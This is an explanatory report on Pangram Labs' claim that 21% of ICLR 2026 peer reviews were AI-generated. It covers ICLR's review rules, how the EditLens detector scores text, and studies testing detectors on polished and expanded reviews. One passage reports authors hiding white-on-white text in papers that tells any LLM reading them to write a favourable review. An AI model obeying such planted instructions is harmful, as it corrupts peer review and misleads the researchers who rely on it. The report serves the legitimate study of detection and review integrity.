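# The finding that 21% of ICLR 2026 peer reviews were AI-generated

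## How ICLR reviews papers and what it allowed AI to do

In November 2025 Pangram Labs, a New York company that makes software for detecting AI-written text, scanned the peer reviews of the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference. It labelled 21% of them, 15,899 reviews, as fully AI-generated. *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) announced the result on 18 November. *Nature* covered it before the end of the month, and *Major AI conference flooded with peer reviews written fully by AI* (Pam, 2025) excerpted the *Nature* article at length. Semafor repeated the figure in March 2026 in *AI conference rejects papers over AI use*.

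In peer review, independent experts judge a piece of research before a journal or conference publishes it. Machine learning researchers publish mostly at annual conferences, so acceptance at ICLR helps a career roughly as much as acceptance by a good journal does in other sciences. In an ICLR blog post explaining their submission rules, the chairs of the 2027 conference say that reviewers judge correctness and significance. They describe correctness as mostly objective, though it can take a lot of work to check, and significance as entirely subjective, a matter of a research community's taste in problems. Reviewers who use a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system that writes text on request, to produce a whole review may be handing over both judgements.

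### From submission to decision

Authors submitting to ICLR 2026 had to send in an abstract by 19 September 2025 and the full text, nine pages at most, by 24 September, according to ICLR's guide for authors. They submitted through OpenReview, the website where ICLR runs its reviewing and publishes papers and reviews. The process was double blind, meaning that authors and reviewers could not see each other's identities.

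Reviewers then bid for the papers they wanted to read. Each paper had an area chair, a researcher who oversees the reviews of a set of papers and recommends a decision on each. According to its instructions for senior area chairs, ICLR automatically assigned three reviewers to each paper. The area chair could replace up to two of them and had to add a fourth by hand. The aim was for every paper to have at least three good reviews by the time its authors saw them.

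Reviewers had about three weeks, from 10 October to 1 November. In its reviewer guide, ICLR asked them to summarize what the paper claims to contribute, list its strong and weak points, recommend accepting or rejecting it with one or two main reasons, give arguments for that recommendation, and ask the authors questions. Each reviewer also scored the paper 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10, where 4 meant a weak reject and 6 a weak accept.

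Authors saw their reviews on 11 November. Until 3 December they could post replies, run further experiments and upload a revised paper, and reviewers could change their scores in response. After that, the reviewers and the area chair were to confer in private, with a video meeting if the paper was borderline. The area chair then wrote a meta-review, a short text that weighs the reviews and recommends acceptance or rejection. Senior area chairs, each overseeing about 15 area chairs, compared these recommendations to keep standards consistent and took hard cases to the program chairs, the organisers responsible for the conference's rules and final decisions. ICLR had set 22 January 2026 as the date for telling authors the decisions.

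Reviewers' scores inform this decision but do not determine it. Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2026 statistics*, an independent tally dated 28 January, lists an average score of 4.21 for all submissions and 5.39 for accepted ones, slightly below a weak accept. At least one accepted paper averaged only 2.5.

Midway through the 2026 discussion period, someone exploited OpenReview's API to collect and release the names of authors, reviewers and area chairs for a large part of the submissions. Reports of attempted collusion, threats and harassment followed, and reviewers felt pressured to change their scores. According to ICLR's later account, the organisers reset every score to its value before the authors replied, froze the discussion and gave each paper a new area chair, who had to infer how the discussion would have ended. The organisers later found that the relation between reviewers' opinions and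 acceptance was similar to that of earlier years. Still, the first-round reviews, which Pangram scanned, probably influenced decisions more than usual because reviewers could no longer revise them.

### Why an outside company could scan the reviews

ICLR posts every review publicly on OpenReview without the reviewer's name and keeps it there even if the paper is rejected, whereas many conferences keep the reviews of rejected papers private. Papers withdrawn after the deadline also stay public. Emi says this openness made the analysis possible. Pangram downloaded the papers and reviews through a public interface and did not need the organisers' permission. It published its post one week after the reviews appeared.

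The archive also includes reviews from before chatbots were in general use. Anyone can check how often a detection tool raises false alarms by running it on reviews from 2022, when hardly any reviewer could have had an LLM write one. The archive does not record how reviewers wrote their reviews, so outsiders have to infer this from the finished text and the score.

### How many papers, and who reviews them

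ICLR (2026) published figures on its review process in a retrospective on 31 March 2026. The conference received 19,525 valid submissions. Organisers rejected 779 of them for breaking a rule (a "desk rejection"), and authors withdrew another 5,042. The 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews, about 4.2 per reviewer and just under four per submission. ICLR accepted 5,355 papers, which is 27.4% of all submissions and about 39% of those that were neither desk-rejected nor withdrawn.

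Submissions had risen steeply for years. The table's counts for 2022 and 2023 come from Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2023 statistics*, and the rest come from ICLR's 2025 and 2026 fact sheets. The 2024 row is calculated by subtracting the year-on-year changes in the 2025 sheet from the 2025 figures.

| Conference year | Submissions | Reviewers | Area chairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 3,422 | – | – |
| 2023 | 4,955 | – | – |
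| 2024 | 7,262 | 8,950 | 624 |
| 2025 | 11,603 | 18,325 | 823 |
| 2026 | 19,525 | 21,674 | 1,634 |

Between 2025 and 2026, submissions rose by 68% and the number of reviewers by 18%. The organisers roughly doubled the number of area chairs, so each handled fewer papers than the year before, but the average reviewer's load rose from 2.6 papers to 4.2 by the retrospective's count. The fact sheet lists more reviewers for 2026, perhaps because some people signed up and never delivered a review, and its count gives an average of about 3.5 papers.

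Other conferences grew as well. The 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence drew nearly 29,000 submissions, about twice as many as the year before, and its programme committee tripled to 28,000 people (Verma, 2026, *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*). Hiemstra (2026) gave an informal figure of 60,000 submissions for ICLR 2027 and shared a post in which the researcher Denny Zhou wrote that the conference had received more submissions than in all its earlier years combined.

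The field is growing so fast that it has more newcomers than experts, and ICLR has dealt with the shortage partly through reciprocal reviewers, authors who must review other papers as a condition of submitting their own. For 2026, every submission needed at least one author registered to review at least three papers, and anyone named on three or more submissions had to review at least six. Authors qualified if they had had a paper accepted at ICLR, at one of two comparable conferences or in an equivalent journal. A paper was exempt if none of its authors qualified. According to the 2027 chairs, about 20% of 2026 submissions had no reciprocal reviewer, and among those that went to full review, the acceptance rate was about half that of papers with an author on the programme committee.

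Many of the people reviewing in October 2025 had therefore not fully volunteered, and they had their own papers at stake. If they were late, they and their co-authors could not see the reviews of their own work until they had finished. Authors on three or more papers who had not submitted their reviews by the start of the discussion risked desk rejection. A low-quality review could also lead to desk rejection, but only if an area chair noticed it, issued a warning and saw no improvement. A missed deadline is much easier to spot than a careless review. Verma, writing about peer review in general, points out that graduate students and other early-career researchers do much of the work unpaid, and thinks the temptation to automate it is real.

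### What the rules allowed

The 2026 program chairs did not ban LLMs but set two policies on their use, both based on the conference's existing Code of Ethics. Anyone who uses an LLM must disclose it, because the Code requires people to acknowledge all contributions to research. Authors and reviewers are also responsible for whatever they submit, including anything an LLM wrote, because the Code forbids deliberately false or misleading claims. ICLR (2025) restated both policies on 19 November, the day after Pangram's post, when it announced how it would respond to the complaints.

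Authors could use an LLM to draft text, suggest ideas, write code or analyse results, provided they described any significant use in the paper. They could not list it as an author. If the LLM produced a substantial falsehood or plagiarised text, ICLR treated this as the authors' own violation.

ICLR endorsed reviewers using LLMs to improve grammar and clarity, but required them to disclose even this use in a field on the review form. Reviewers who didn't disclose it risked having their own papers desk-rejected. Area chairs had to follow the same disclosure rule when writing meta-reviews. ICLR's chairs pointed to "two potential Code of Ethics violations" when an LLM generates a review from scratch. The first concerns responsibility, because reviewers bear the consequences of any falsehood, hallucination or misrepresentation in the text. The second concerns confidentiality, because reviewers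 must protect unpublished papers. A reviewer who exposes one by using an LLM could have all their own submissions desk-rejected.

Emi's summary of this passage is stricter than the original. Emi writes that a reviewer who submits a fully generated review may violate the Code by passing off an outside opinion as their own. That is a reasonable reading of "misrepresentation", and many researchers would agree with it, but the chairs instead tied the first violation to errors in the text. Read literally, the two policies would allow a reviewer to have an LLM write an accurate review, as long as the reviewer disclosed this and kept the paper confidential, for example by running the model on their own computer. However, the reviewer guide permits LLMs as a "general-purpose writing assistance tool", and writing the entire review is hard to describe as assistance.

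The chairs approved LLM help with wording and warned about reviews that an LLM writes from scratch, but they did not spell out the many cases in between. A reviewer who writes a full review and has an LLM reword it without adding content produces a polished review, which the rules clearly allow. An expanded review is less clear. The reviewer might read the paper, jot down five objections and have the LLM write them out at length, so the judgement may be entirely the reviewer's even though the LLM wrote most of the sentences.

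The rules also covered hidden instructions. Some authors had put text in their papers, for instance in white on a white background, telling any LLM that read the file to write a favourable review. The chairs classed this as attempted collusion. If it worked, they would hold the reviewer responsible along with the authors.

### How to describe a detector's errors

Outsiders could not watch the reviews being written, so the evidence comes from a detector, which is software that estimates whether an AI wrote a text, or how much of it. Two rates describe how well a detector works. The true positive rate is the share of texts it should flag that it does flag. The false positive rate is the share of texts it should not flag that it flags anyway.

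Suppose LLMs wrote 200 of 1,000 reviews outright and people wrote the other 800. A detector that flags 180 of the 200 and 8 of the 800 has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. Counting its 188 flags would put the AI share at 18.8%, slightly below the true 20%, because it missed 20 AI reviews but wrongly flagged only 8 human ones. People wrote about 4% of the flagged reviews. If people had written all 1,000 reviews, the same detector would have wrongly flagged about ten.

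A false positive rate also depends on which texts we decide the detector should not flag. Say that 100 of the 800 human reviewers had an LLM polish their wording, and that all 8 false alarms were for their reviews. The rate is still 1% overall, but it is 8% for the polished reviews, which ICLR permits, and zero for reviews that no LLM touched. Emi gives a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000 for the model that graded the ICLR reviews, but that figure is for fully human-written text, so a reviewer who wrote every argument and had an LLM fix the English can't use it to estimate the chance of being flagged.

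## Pangram's scan of 75,800 ICLR reviews

### Complaints and an offer of a reward

Authors began complaining soon after ICLR released the reviews on 11 November 2025. A researcher's blog post, *ICLR, LLM-Generated Reviews, and What the Data Shows*, collects some of the most widely shared cases. One reviewer objected to "too much empty space" in a paper, probably because an LLM had failed to read the figures and treated them as blank space. Another pasted in a chatbot's answer, including its preamble. Emi mentions an author who reported getting 40 AI-generated questions from one reviewer.

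The pasted preamble is close to an admission of AI use. The other two cases are weaker evidence, since a careless human could also complain about white space or ask far too many questions. We also can't tell from a few examples how common the practice was, which is what Emi says Pangram wanted to measure.

Graham Neubig, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, had submitted a paper and suspected that an AI had written some of its reviews, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025). Neubig offered a reward on X to anyone who would run AI detection on all of that year's ICLR submissions and reviews. *Nature* reported that Max Spero, Pangram's chief executive, replied the next day. Pangram later quoted reviewers who were already discussing their own results on 15 November, three days before Emi's announcement.

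Pangram had a commercial interest in the result. Emi founded the company with Spero in 2023 and is its chief technology officer, according to the *Columbia Journalism Review* profile *Pangram Dreams of a Slop-Free Future* (2026). In November 2025, only customers in a private trial could use EditLens, the model that graded the reviews. Emi's announcement promised a public release in early December and urged conferences and publishers to adopt AI detection. Pangram (2025) launched the product on 11 December as Pangram 3.0, with the detailed breakdown into categories as a paid feature, as The Decoder reported. When ICLR accepted the EditLens paper, Emi's *EditLens Accepted Into ICLR 2026* (2026) cited the scan and its press coverage as evidence of the model's impact. In July 2026, Pangram raised another $9 million from investors, according to SiliconANGLE's *Pangram Labs raises $9M to launch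 more accurate AI detection*.

A high share of AI reviews makes detectors like Pangram's look necessary, so outsiders have good reason to check the company's work. Pangram made this easier than it had to by putting its label for every review on a public website, where thousands of reviewers who knew how they had written their own reviews could look for mistakes.

### How Pangram processed the papers and reviews

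Pangram downloaded the submissions from OpenReview as PDFs and extracted the reviews from the "notes" attached to each submission. An ordinary PDF reader often mishandled line numbers, images and tables in the papers, so Pangram used Mistral OCR, a text recognition system that outputs Markdown, a simple notation for headings, bold type and lists. Because LLMs also often write in Markdown, Pangram converted the papers to plain text before testing them to keep the formatting alone from causing false positives.

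Pangram then used different models for papers and reviews. For papers, an older classifier split the text into segments and judged each one separately. A paper's score was the percentage of segments it flagged as containing AI writing. NeurIPS, another large machine learning conference, used Pangram's scores on its own submissions in 2026 and explained that a score of 100% means every word falls in a flagged segment, not that an AI wrote every word.

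EditLens assigned each review as a whole to one of five categories: fully human-written, lightly AI-edited, medium AI-edited, heavily AI-edited, or fully AI-generated. "Fully AI-generated" is measured differently for papers, so the figures for papers and reviews are not on the same scale.

### How EditLens scores a text

In *EditLens*, Thai, Emi and colleagues (2025) set out to estimate how much an LLM had changed a text overall, rather than sort texts into human and AI. Many people write a draft and ask an LLM to improve the wording, and the result doesn't fit neatly into either category. Labelling each sentence as human or AI works if a person writes one paragraph and an LLM writes the next. It makes little sense if an LLM rewords the person's whole draft, because every sentence then has something of both.

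Pangram needed example texts whose origins it knew, so it collected product and business reviews, short stories, educational web pages and news articles written by humans before 2022. Three LLMs (GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) then wrote new counterparts to these texts and edited the originals. The 303 editing instructions ranged from correcting the grammar to adding detail or rewriting everything in different words. The dataset had about 68,000 texts and cost roughly $530 to make.

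The researchers had both the original and the edited version of each text, so they could measure how far apart the two were. They used an embedding model, which turns a text into a vector, or a long list of numbers. Texts with similar content get vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine distance between an original and its edited version is one minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors. It is 0 for identical texts and grows as the edited version differs more from the original. Thai and colleagues also tried measuring the share of phrases in the edited text that had a close equivalent in the original, and this worked about equally well.

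They then turned the distance into a training target between 0 and 1. Any distance up to 0.03 counted as 0, fully human, since a new comma or a corrected typo doesn't change who wrote a text. Any distance of 0.15 or more counted as 1, fully AI-generated. In between, the target rose in a straight line:

target = (distance − 0.03) / (0.15 − 0.03)

An edited text at a distance of 0.09 from its original would get a target of 0.5.

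The upper limit matters for the ICLR figure because it determines which reviews count as fully AI-generated. Thai and colleagues chose 0.15 because it best separated texts that LLMs had written from scratch from the most heavily edited human ones. Beyond that point, they consider that the LLM has effectively rewritten the document and treat it as fully AI-generated. EditLens measures how much of the text came from the machine, so a person's draft can have the same target as a text that no person drafted, if the LLM changed it enough. The top category can therefore include reviews that a person partly wrote.

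To check that the distances matched what people notice, the researchers showed three annotators, all very familiar with AI writing, 100 human texts with two edited versions each and asked which version contained more AI editing. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. Treating the cosine distance as a fourth annotator gave an alpha of 0.67. When they sorted the distances into four to six bands, agreement fell to between 0.50 and 0.55. The measure therefore ranks edits fairly well but is less reliable at sorting them into bands, and the ICLR results are reported in such categories.

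When someone scans a real review, there is no earlier draft to compare it with. Thai and colleagues dealt with this by using the originals only to calculate the targets. The model itself, built on an open LLM with 24 billion parameters, got only the edited text as input and learned to predict the target from features of the writing. In theory, the best it can do is to give the average:

best prediction for a text y = E[distance(X, y) | Y = y]

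Here X is the unknown original. Many originals could have led to the same finished text, so the formula averages the distance over all of them, giving more weight to the likelier ones. If two reviewers submit nearly identical text, EditLens has to give them nearly the same score, even if one spent a day on a rough draft that an LLM then rewrote and the other just uploaded the paper and asked for a review. This is because the score depends only on the finished text.

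The best versions of the model estimated the probability that a text belonged in each of four bands, from least to most AI editing. The score was the average of the bands' midpoints, weighted by those probabilities. Cut-offs then turned the score into a category. In the research paper, Thai and colleagues used the two cut-offs that best separated human, edited and generated text on a held-out set of texts. Emi's announcement gives no cut-offs for the five categories in the ICLR scan. The product that Pangram launched in December had only four categories, and according to The Decoder the company admits that the boundaries are "more of an art than a science." Pangram later published cut-offs of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 for version 3.3, but it had rescaled the scores by then, so these can't be applied to the 2025 results.

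Pangram can label a text fully AI when ChatGPT has heavily rewritten a person's work, as an example from the company's own account of the product shows. The company had ChatGPT edit a human-written paragraph about the novelist Kazuo Ishiguro in three ways. The version cleaned up for a literary journal scored 0.52, "lightly edited", and the version with more vibrant language scored 0.79, "moderately edited". The rewrite in Ishiguro's style scored 0.89, and Pangram labelled it fully AI, although a person had supplied all the ideas.

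Thai and colleagues found a similar pattern when they applied nine standard commands from Grammarly, a writing assistant, to 197 human texts. The command to fix mistakes raised the score least, while the commands to summarize a text or make it more detailed raised it most. Expanding notes into a full review is similar to making a text more detailed. Repeated editing also raised the average score, so a review edited several times with an LLM is more likely to get a high score than one edited once.

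The company's own tests suggest that it is much harder to tell edited text from generated text than to tell untouched human writing from generated text. When Thai and colleagues tested only whether a text was fully AI-generated, counting edited texts as not fully generated, their best model was right 96.4% of the time. Its 3.6% error rate is far higher than the 1 in 10,000 that Emi gives for fully human text. Performance also dropped somewhat on emails, which were missing from the training data, and on text from an LLM that was not used in training. The training data in the research paper included no peer reviews either.

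### What the scan found

EditLens put 15,899 reviews in its top category. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026), which used labels downloaded from Pangram, gives the total as 75,800 reviews of 19,490 papers, so the share is 20.97%. ICLR's final count was 339 reviews higher, perhaps because some arrived after Pangram downloaded the data. Even if none of the extra reviews were AI-generated, the share would still round to 21%.

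EditLens also found some AI involvement, from light editing to full generation, in more than half of all reviews, so at least 22,000 must have fallen into the three edited categories. Most of these could be within ICLR's rules. Emi acknowledges this and says the aim was not to call out individual offenders.

If the 21% of reviews labelled as AI-generated had been distributed among papers at random, a paper with four reviews, about the average, would have had a 61% chance of getting at least one (1 − 0.79⁴). Baumann and colleagues found that 8,015 papers, or 41% of those scanned, had at least one AI review and at least one human one. The true share of papers with an AI-labelled review is probably higher, because the study compared scores with final decisions and would have had to exclude withdrawn papers.

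Pangram flagged a far smaller share of the papers than of the reviews as AI-generated. Emi reports that 61% of submissions were mostly human-written and that 9% had more than 50% AI content. He wrote that "several hundred" papers were fully AI-generated, while *Nature* reported 199, or 1%. ICLR had rejected and removed some AI-generated papers before Pangram could download them, so the real number of such submissions was higher.

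Plagiarism Today suggests that AI use was lower in papers than in reviews because researchers want to write their papers and do so on their own timetable, whereas reviews are a chore with a tight deadline. That's plausible, especially given how ICLR recruits its reviewers, but comparing 21% with 1% exaggerates the difference. A nine-page paper usually has several authors and goes through many drafts, and it counted as fully AI-generated only if every segment was flagged, while EditLens gave each review of a few hundred words a single grade.

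Pangram also reported that AI-labelled reviews were longer and gave higher scores.

Several reviewers looked up their own reviews and posted the results. Pangram quotes Ana Marasović, who used an LLM to smooth the English in some of her reviews and found that EditLens labelled all of them fully human-written. Rising Zhang wrote five reviews in Chinese and used GPT to translate them into English. EditLens rated one as lightly edited, two as moderately edited and two as heavily edited, but none as fully AI-generated, even though GPT had chosen every English word. These reports are encouraging for Pangram, but the company picked them, and reviewers who had broken the rules had little reason to confirm publicly that the detector was right.

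### The control on 2022 reviews

Pangram tested for false alarms by running EditLens on all the reviews from ICLR 2022, which predate the release of ChatGPT by about a year. EditLens labelled about 1 in 1,000 as lightly edited, 1 in 5,000 as medium edited, 1 in 10,000 as heavily edited, and none as fully AI-generated. According to Plagiarism Today, 12 of the more than 10,000 reviews received some kind of AI label.

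This is strong evidence on one point. Suppose that people had written all 75,800 reviews of 2026 without any help from AI, and take Emi's false positive rate of 1 in 10,000. The expected number of false flags would be

75,800 × 1/10,000 ≈ 8

EditLens flagged 15,899 reviews. If people had written all 75,800 without AI, it would have needed a false positive rate of 21% to flag that many, about 2,100 times the stated rate.

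This doesn't depend on Pangram's stated error rate. If a detector makes no errors in 10,000 trials, a standard rule of thumb puts its highest plausible error rate at about 3 in 10,000, which would mean only about 23 false flags among the 75,800 reviews. The lower categories are similar. At 12 errors per 10,000, about 90 reviews written without AI would have received some AI label in 2026, but more than 37,900 reviews received one. Reviewers clearly used LLMs for a large share of these reviews.

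The control can't show whether an LLM wrote a flagged review entirely or worked from a reviewer's draft or notes. Reviewers in 2022 had no ChatGPT to polish drafts or expand notes, so the control contains no reviews of either kind, and those are the ones EditLens is most likely to confuse with fully generated reviews. Suppose reviewers in 2025 had an LLM polish 20,000 reviews and EditLens put 5% of them in its top category. Then 1,000 of the 15,899 reviews in that category would be polished reviews, which ICLR allowed, and the 2022 results would be the same. To find the real percentage, someone has to run the detector on human reviews that LLMs have polished. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) did this and found that Pangram classifies some polished reviews as AI-generated.

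A larger sample or a better-trained model might not help much with expanded reviews. The finished review is far from the reviewer's notes in wording and probably in content, so "fully AI-generated" may be the correct label by the standard that Thai and colleagues used in training. EditLens was not designed to determine whether the reviewer handed over their judgement.

Emi tries to answer that question by comparing scores. If reviewers were only using AI to phrase their own opinions, Emi argues, AI reviews and human reviews should have the same average score, and they don't. But reviewers who are generous, rushed or less expert might be more likely to use an LLM for the writing, and their scores could differ from other reviewers' even if they made up their own minds about every paper.

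The control has other gaps. It doesn't measure how many AI reviews EditLens missed, since there were none in 2022, and *ICLR, LLM-Generated Reviews, and What the Data Shows* reports that the 2026 scan seems to have missed some clearly LLM-written reviews. People who read a lot of AI text may also have begun to write more like it, which would make the human reviews of 2025 harder to classify than those of 2021. Emi concedes that Pangram had trained on some of the older conference papers it used to test its paper classifier, but does not say whether it had trained EditLens on any of the 2022 reviews. Still, none of these gaps seems likely to mean that EditLens made thousands of errors rather than a handful.

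### Earlier estimates of AI use in reviews

Researchers had been measuring AI use in peer review for more than a year before Pangram's scan. *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (Liang, Izzo et al., 2024) examined reviews from ICLR, NeurIPS, a language processing conference and a robot learning conference. Reviewers wrote these within about a year of ChatGPT's release, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. The paper estimated that LLMs had substantially modified (beyond fixing spelling and grammar) between 6.5% and 16.9% of the text. The figure for ICLR 2024 was 10.6%. The paper found no sign of such changes in reviews for the *Nature* family of journals.

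Their method estimates the share of AI text in a whole collection of reviews, without identifying individual AI reviews. It compares the collection's word frequencies with those in known human and known AI reviews, and finds the mixture of the two that fits best. This avoids accusing anyone, but nobody can convert the share of text into a number of reviews without knowing how the AI text was distributed among them.

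In *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews*, Shen and Wang (2026) trained a detector on human reviews from 2021 and on reviews that the LLM DeepSeek Reasoner wrote for papers from the same period. They then applied it, unchanged, to the reviews of about 500 ICLR papers from each year from 2022 to 2025. It flagged 2 of 1,937 reviews from 2022, none of 1,887 from 2023, 133 of 1,818 from 2024 (7.3%) and 392 of 1,961 from 2025 (20.0%). For the journal *Nature Communications*, the flagged share rose from zero in 2022 to 1.7% in 2024 and 12.3% in 2025.

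The near-zero results for 2022 and 2023 are good evidence that the rise is real, because reviewers for ICLR 2023 mostly wrote their reviews just before ChatGPT came out. The exact percentages are less reliable. Shen and Wang made all their AI examples with one LLM and one prompt, and they acknowledge that their detector might not work as well on text from ChatGPT or Gemini. Their study, an independent project for a university course, also classified reviews only as human or AI, with no category for edited ones.

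The table compares these figures with Pangram's. It also includes an estimate for ICLR 2024 that *Are we still able to recognize pearls?* (2026) lists in a survey of earlier studies.

| Source | Reviews | What the estimate counts | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | ICLR 2024 | Share of text that LLMs substantially modified | 10.6% |
| Study listed in *Are we still able to recognize pearls?* | ICLR 2024 | Reviews written with AI assistance | At least 15.8% |
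| Shen and Wang | ICLR 2024, sample | Reviews that a two-way detector classed as AI | 7.3% |
| Shen and Wang | ICLR 2025, sample | Reviews that a two-way detector classed as AI | 20.0% |
| Emi | ICLR 2026, nearly all | Reviews in EditLens's "fully AI-generated" category | 21.0% |

The last two rows come from different detectors, so the one-percentage-point change between them can't show whether AI reviewing had levelled off by ICLR 2026. Three estimates for the same conference, ICLR 2024, range from 7.3% to 15.8%, and the sampling error in Shen and Wang's 2025 figure alone is nearly two points in either direction.

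The estimates vary partly because the studies measure different things. If an LLM wrote 10 out of 100 equally long reviews outright and rewrote half the sentences in another 20, then 20% of the text would be AI-generated, 10% of the reviews would be fully AI-generated, and 30% would have had some AI assistance.

Detectors can also disagree about the same reviews. *Sem-Detect* (Duarte, Tufts and colleagues, 2026) introduces a detector that looks at the points a review makes as well as its style, on the theory that LLMs reviewing the same paper tend to raise the same points. The paper compares it with EditLens on the reviews of about 600 ICLR 2026 papers. EditLens classed 24% of the reviews as AI-generated, while Sem-Detect classed only 5% that way and 61% as human reviews that an LLM had refined.

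## Tests of what the detector counts as fully AI-generated

EditLens and Sem-Detect gave sharply different results for the same ICLR reviews. Since reading those reviews more closely can't resolve the difference, researchers can create reviews in known ways and check which ones a detector labels AI-generated.

Saha, Juneja and colleagues did this on a large scale in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*. The paper appeared in March 2026 and was part of that year's International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). It is the most direct test of the 21% figure so far, because it tested Pangram's own product on peer reviews, including polished and expanded ones.

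### Reviews with a known history

Saha and colleagues began with 3,499 human reviews of 1,086 papers, all from conferences held in 2017 or earlier. They then had LLMs produce new reviews of the same papers with different amounts of human input.

One prompt gave an LLM only the submitted paper and the conference's reviewing guidelines, to imitate a reviewer who contributes nothing. A more elaborate prompt added general advice on how to review well, which several conferences publish, but no opinion about the paper.

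For expanded reviews, an LLM first reduced a human review to its key points, 163 words on average. An LLM with access to the paper then elaborated on those points to produce reviews averaging 679 words. For polished reviews, the LLM got the human review but not the paper. The researchers prompted it to improve the wording and keep every argument, and they discarded any result more than 1.25 times as long as the original.

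The dataset has an easy part and a hard part. In the easy part, two LLMs from 2024 wrote 18,122 reviews, using one prompt for each level of human input. In the hard part, five LLMs, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote 26,535 reviews of 158 papers, using at least four prompts per level. The hard part is the better guide to ICLR 2026, where reviewers could use any model and any prompt. The dataset's 50,156 reviews also include 2,000 that a commercial tool reworded to disguise the use of AI.

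The researchers tested five detectors. Two are commercial products, GPTZero and Pangram 3.0, the version of EditLens launched in December 2025. The other three (Fast-DetectGPT, LogLikelihood and Binoculars) are free and use a language model to measure how predictable a text is, since LLMs tend to choose more predictable words than people do. Saha and colleagues set the thresholds for these three so that they flagged none of a separate batch of human-written reviews.

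Pangram and GPTZero sort texts into "AI", "Mixed" and "Human". The researchers counted only "AI" as a flag, so a "Mixed" result did not count against a reviewer. The table shows the percentage of reviews each detector flagged in the hard part and its result on the original human reviews.

| Detector | AI, basic prompt | AI, elaborate prompt | Expanded from notes | Polished | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
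| Pangram | 97.0 | 99.3 | 92.6 | 3.1 | 0.0 |
| GPTZero | 96.0 | 95.8 | 89.4 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 72.1 | 68.2 | 63.1 | 4.6 | 0.2 |
| LogLikelihood | 46.0 | 40.9 | 30.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Binoculars | 21.6 | 22.3 | 14.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

Pangram did very well on reviews written entirely by a person or entirely by an LLM. Its zero false positives on human reviews may slightly overstate its accuracy, because the old reviews are public and Pangram could have trained on them. But that result agrees with Emi's control on the 2022 reviews.

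The free detectors did much worse than Pangram. Fast-DetectGPT caught nearly all the AI reviews in the easy part, but only about 70% of those in the hard part, which used newer models and more varied prompts. Tools like these give people good reason to distrust AI detectors, but that reason doesn't apply to Pangram.

### Polished reviews

Pangram labelled 3.1% of the polished reviews as AI, 74.7% as human and the remaining 22% or so as mixed. ICLR explicitly allowed reviewers to polish their reviews with an LLM. Saha and colleagues checked the reviews labelled as AI by hand and found that the LLM had added no technical content, so these labels were errors. In one of these reviews, the reviewer had called a paper's theory "just a naive handwaving", and the LLM changed this to a complaint about "unsubstantiated claims".

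The error rate depended on which LLM did the polishing. Pangram flagged 0.5% of the reviews polished by GPT-5, 5.3% of those polished by Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 5.5% of those polished by Qwen3, a Chinese open model. The 3.1% average therefore depends partly on which models the researchers chose. If most ICLR reviewers used ChatGPT, the rate for carefully polished reviews was probably lower.

Reviewers also get help in other ways, and the researchers tried some of them on a smaller scale:

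- They accepted every suggestion that Grammarly made on 100 human reviews. Pangram labelled 89 of the results human, 11 mixed and none AI.
- They translated English reviews into German, Chinese or Japanese and back again, using a different translation service each way, to imitate reviewers who write in another language. Pangram flagged between 1.1% and 4.5% of the reviews that had gone through Chinese, depending on the order of the services.
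- They told the LLM to polish in a more personal style, with British spelling, short sentences and no dashes or semicolons. Pangram flagged 2.4%.

An error rate of 3% is serious for anyone who wants to punish individual reviewers. Saha and colleagues point out that if a conference had 75,000 reviews and all of them were polished, it would lead to 2,250 false accusations. They conclude that a conference can't enforce a rule that allows polishing but bans all other AI use, at least with current detectors. Such errors matter much less for estimating how common AI reviews are, since a few hundred mistakes hardly change a total of 15,899.

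A better detector might not solve the problem. The researchers trained their own classifier on their reviews, and it flagged only 1.4% of the polished reviews while catching almost all the expanded ones. When they left Qwen3's reviews out of the training data and tested the classifier on those, it flagged 11.5% of the polished reviews. New models come out every few months, so a detector will often be used on text from models that weren't in its training data.

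### When a request for polishing adds content

These results apply to careful polishing. Saha and colleagues noticed that LLMs sometimes add new points to a review when the user only wants better English, and traced this to three features of the request: attaching the paper, not telling the LLM to preserve the technical content, and setting a word limit above the length of the draft. LLMs tended to lengthen the review to reach the limit.

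In one example, the reviewer liked the results, asked how part of the model was trained and suggested an application in forecasting. The "polished" version added requests for more ablation studies (experiments that remove one part of a method at a time) and more discussion of a related field, as well as a criticism of one design choice as "somewhat arbitrary". A reviewer who submitted this version without rereading it would have made criticisms they had never thought of.

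The researchers began with requests that had all three features and removed one at a time to measure the effect. Gemini compared each polished review with its original and judged whether the LLM had added technical information. Two of the researchers also judged 50 pairs, and Gemini matched their agreed answer 88% of the time. The share of reviews with new content and the share that Pangram flagged as AI rose and fell together. Pangram flagged about 20% of the loosely polished reviews, more than six times the rate for carefully polished ones.

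It's hard to say how many ICLR reviewers polished their reviews loosely. Attaching the paper seems natural, and few people would think to tell an LLM not to add arguments when they ask it to fix their grammar. ICLR's confidentiality rule gave reviewers a reason not to upload papers, but it didn't discourage the other two mistakes.

It is less clear whether these flags are errors than it was for careful polishing. The reviewer read the paper and formed an opinion, so the review isn't fully AI-generated in the ordinary sense. But the LLM supplied some of the criticism, and the reviewer was responsible for checking it.

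This problem is worse for expanded reviews. Pangram labelled 92.6% of them AI and only 5.8% mixed, even though each started from the points in a real human review. The mixed category is therefore little help in finding them, as expected from how Pangram trained EditLens.

Saha and colleagues conclude that Pangram's claims about ICLR "likely misrepresent the extent of fully AI-generated content", because the 21% may include a substantial share of reviews that people partly wrote. They add that the figure may overstate how many reviewers broke the rules.

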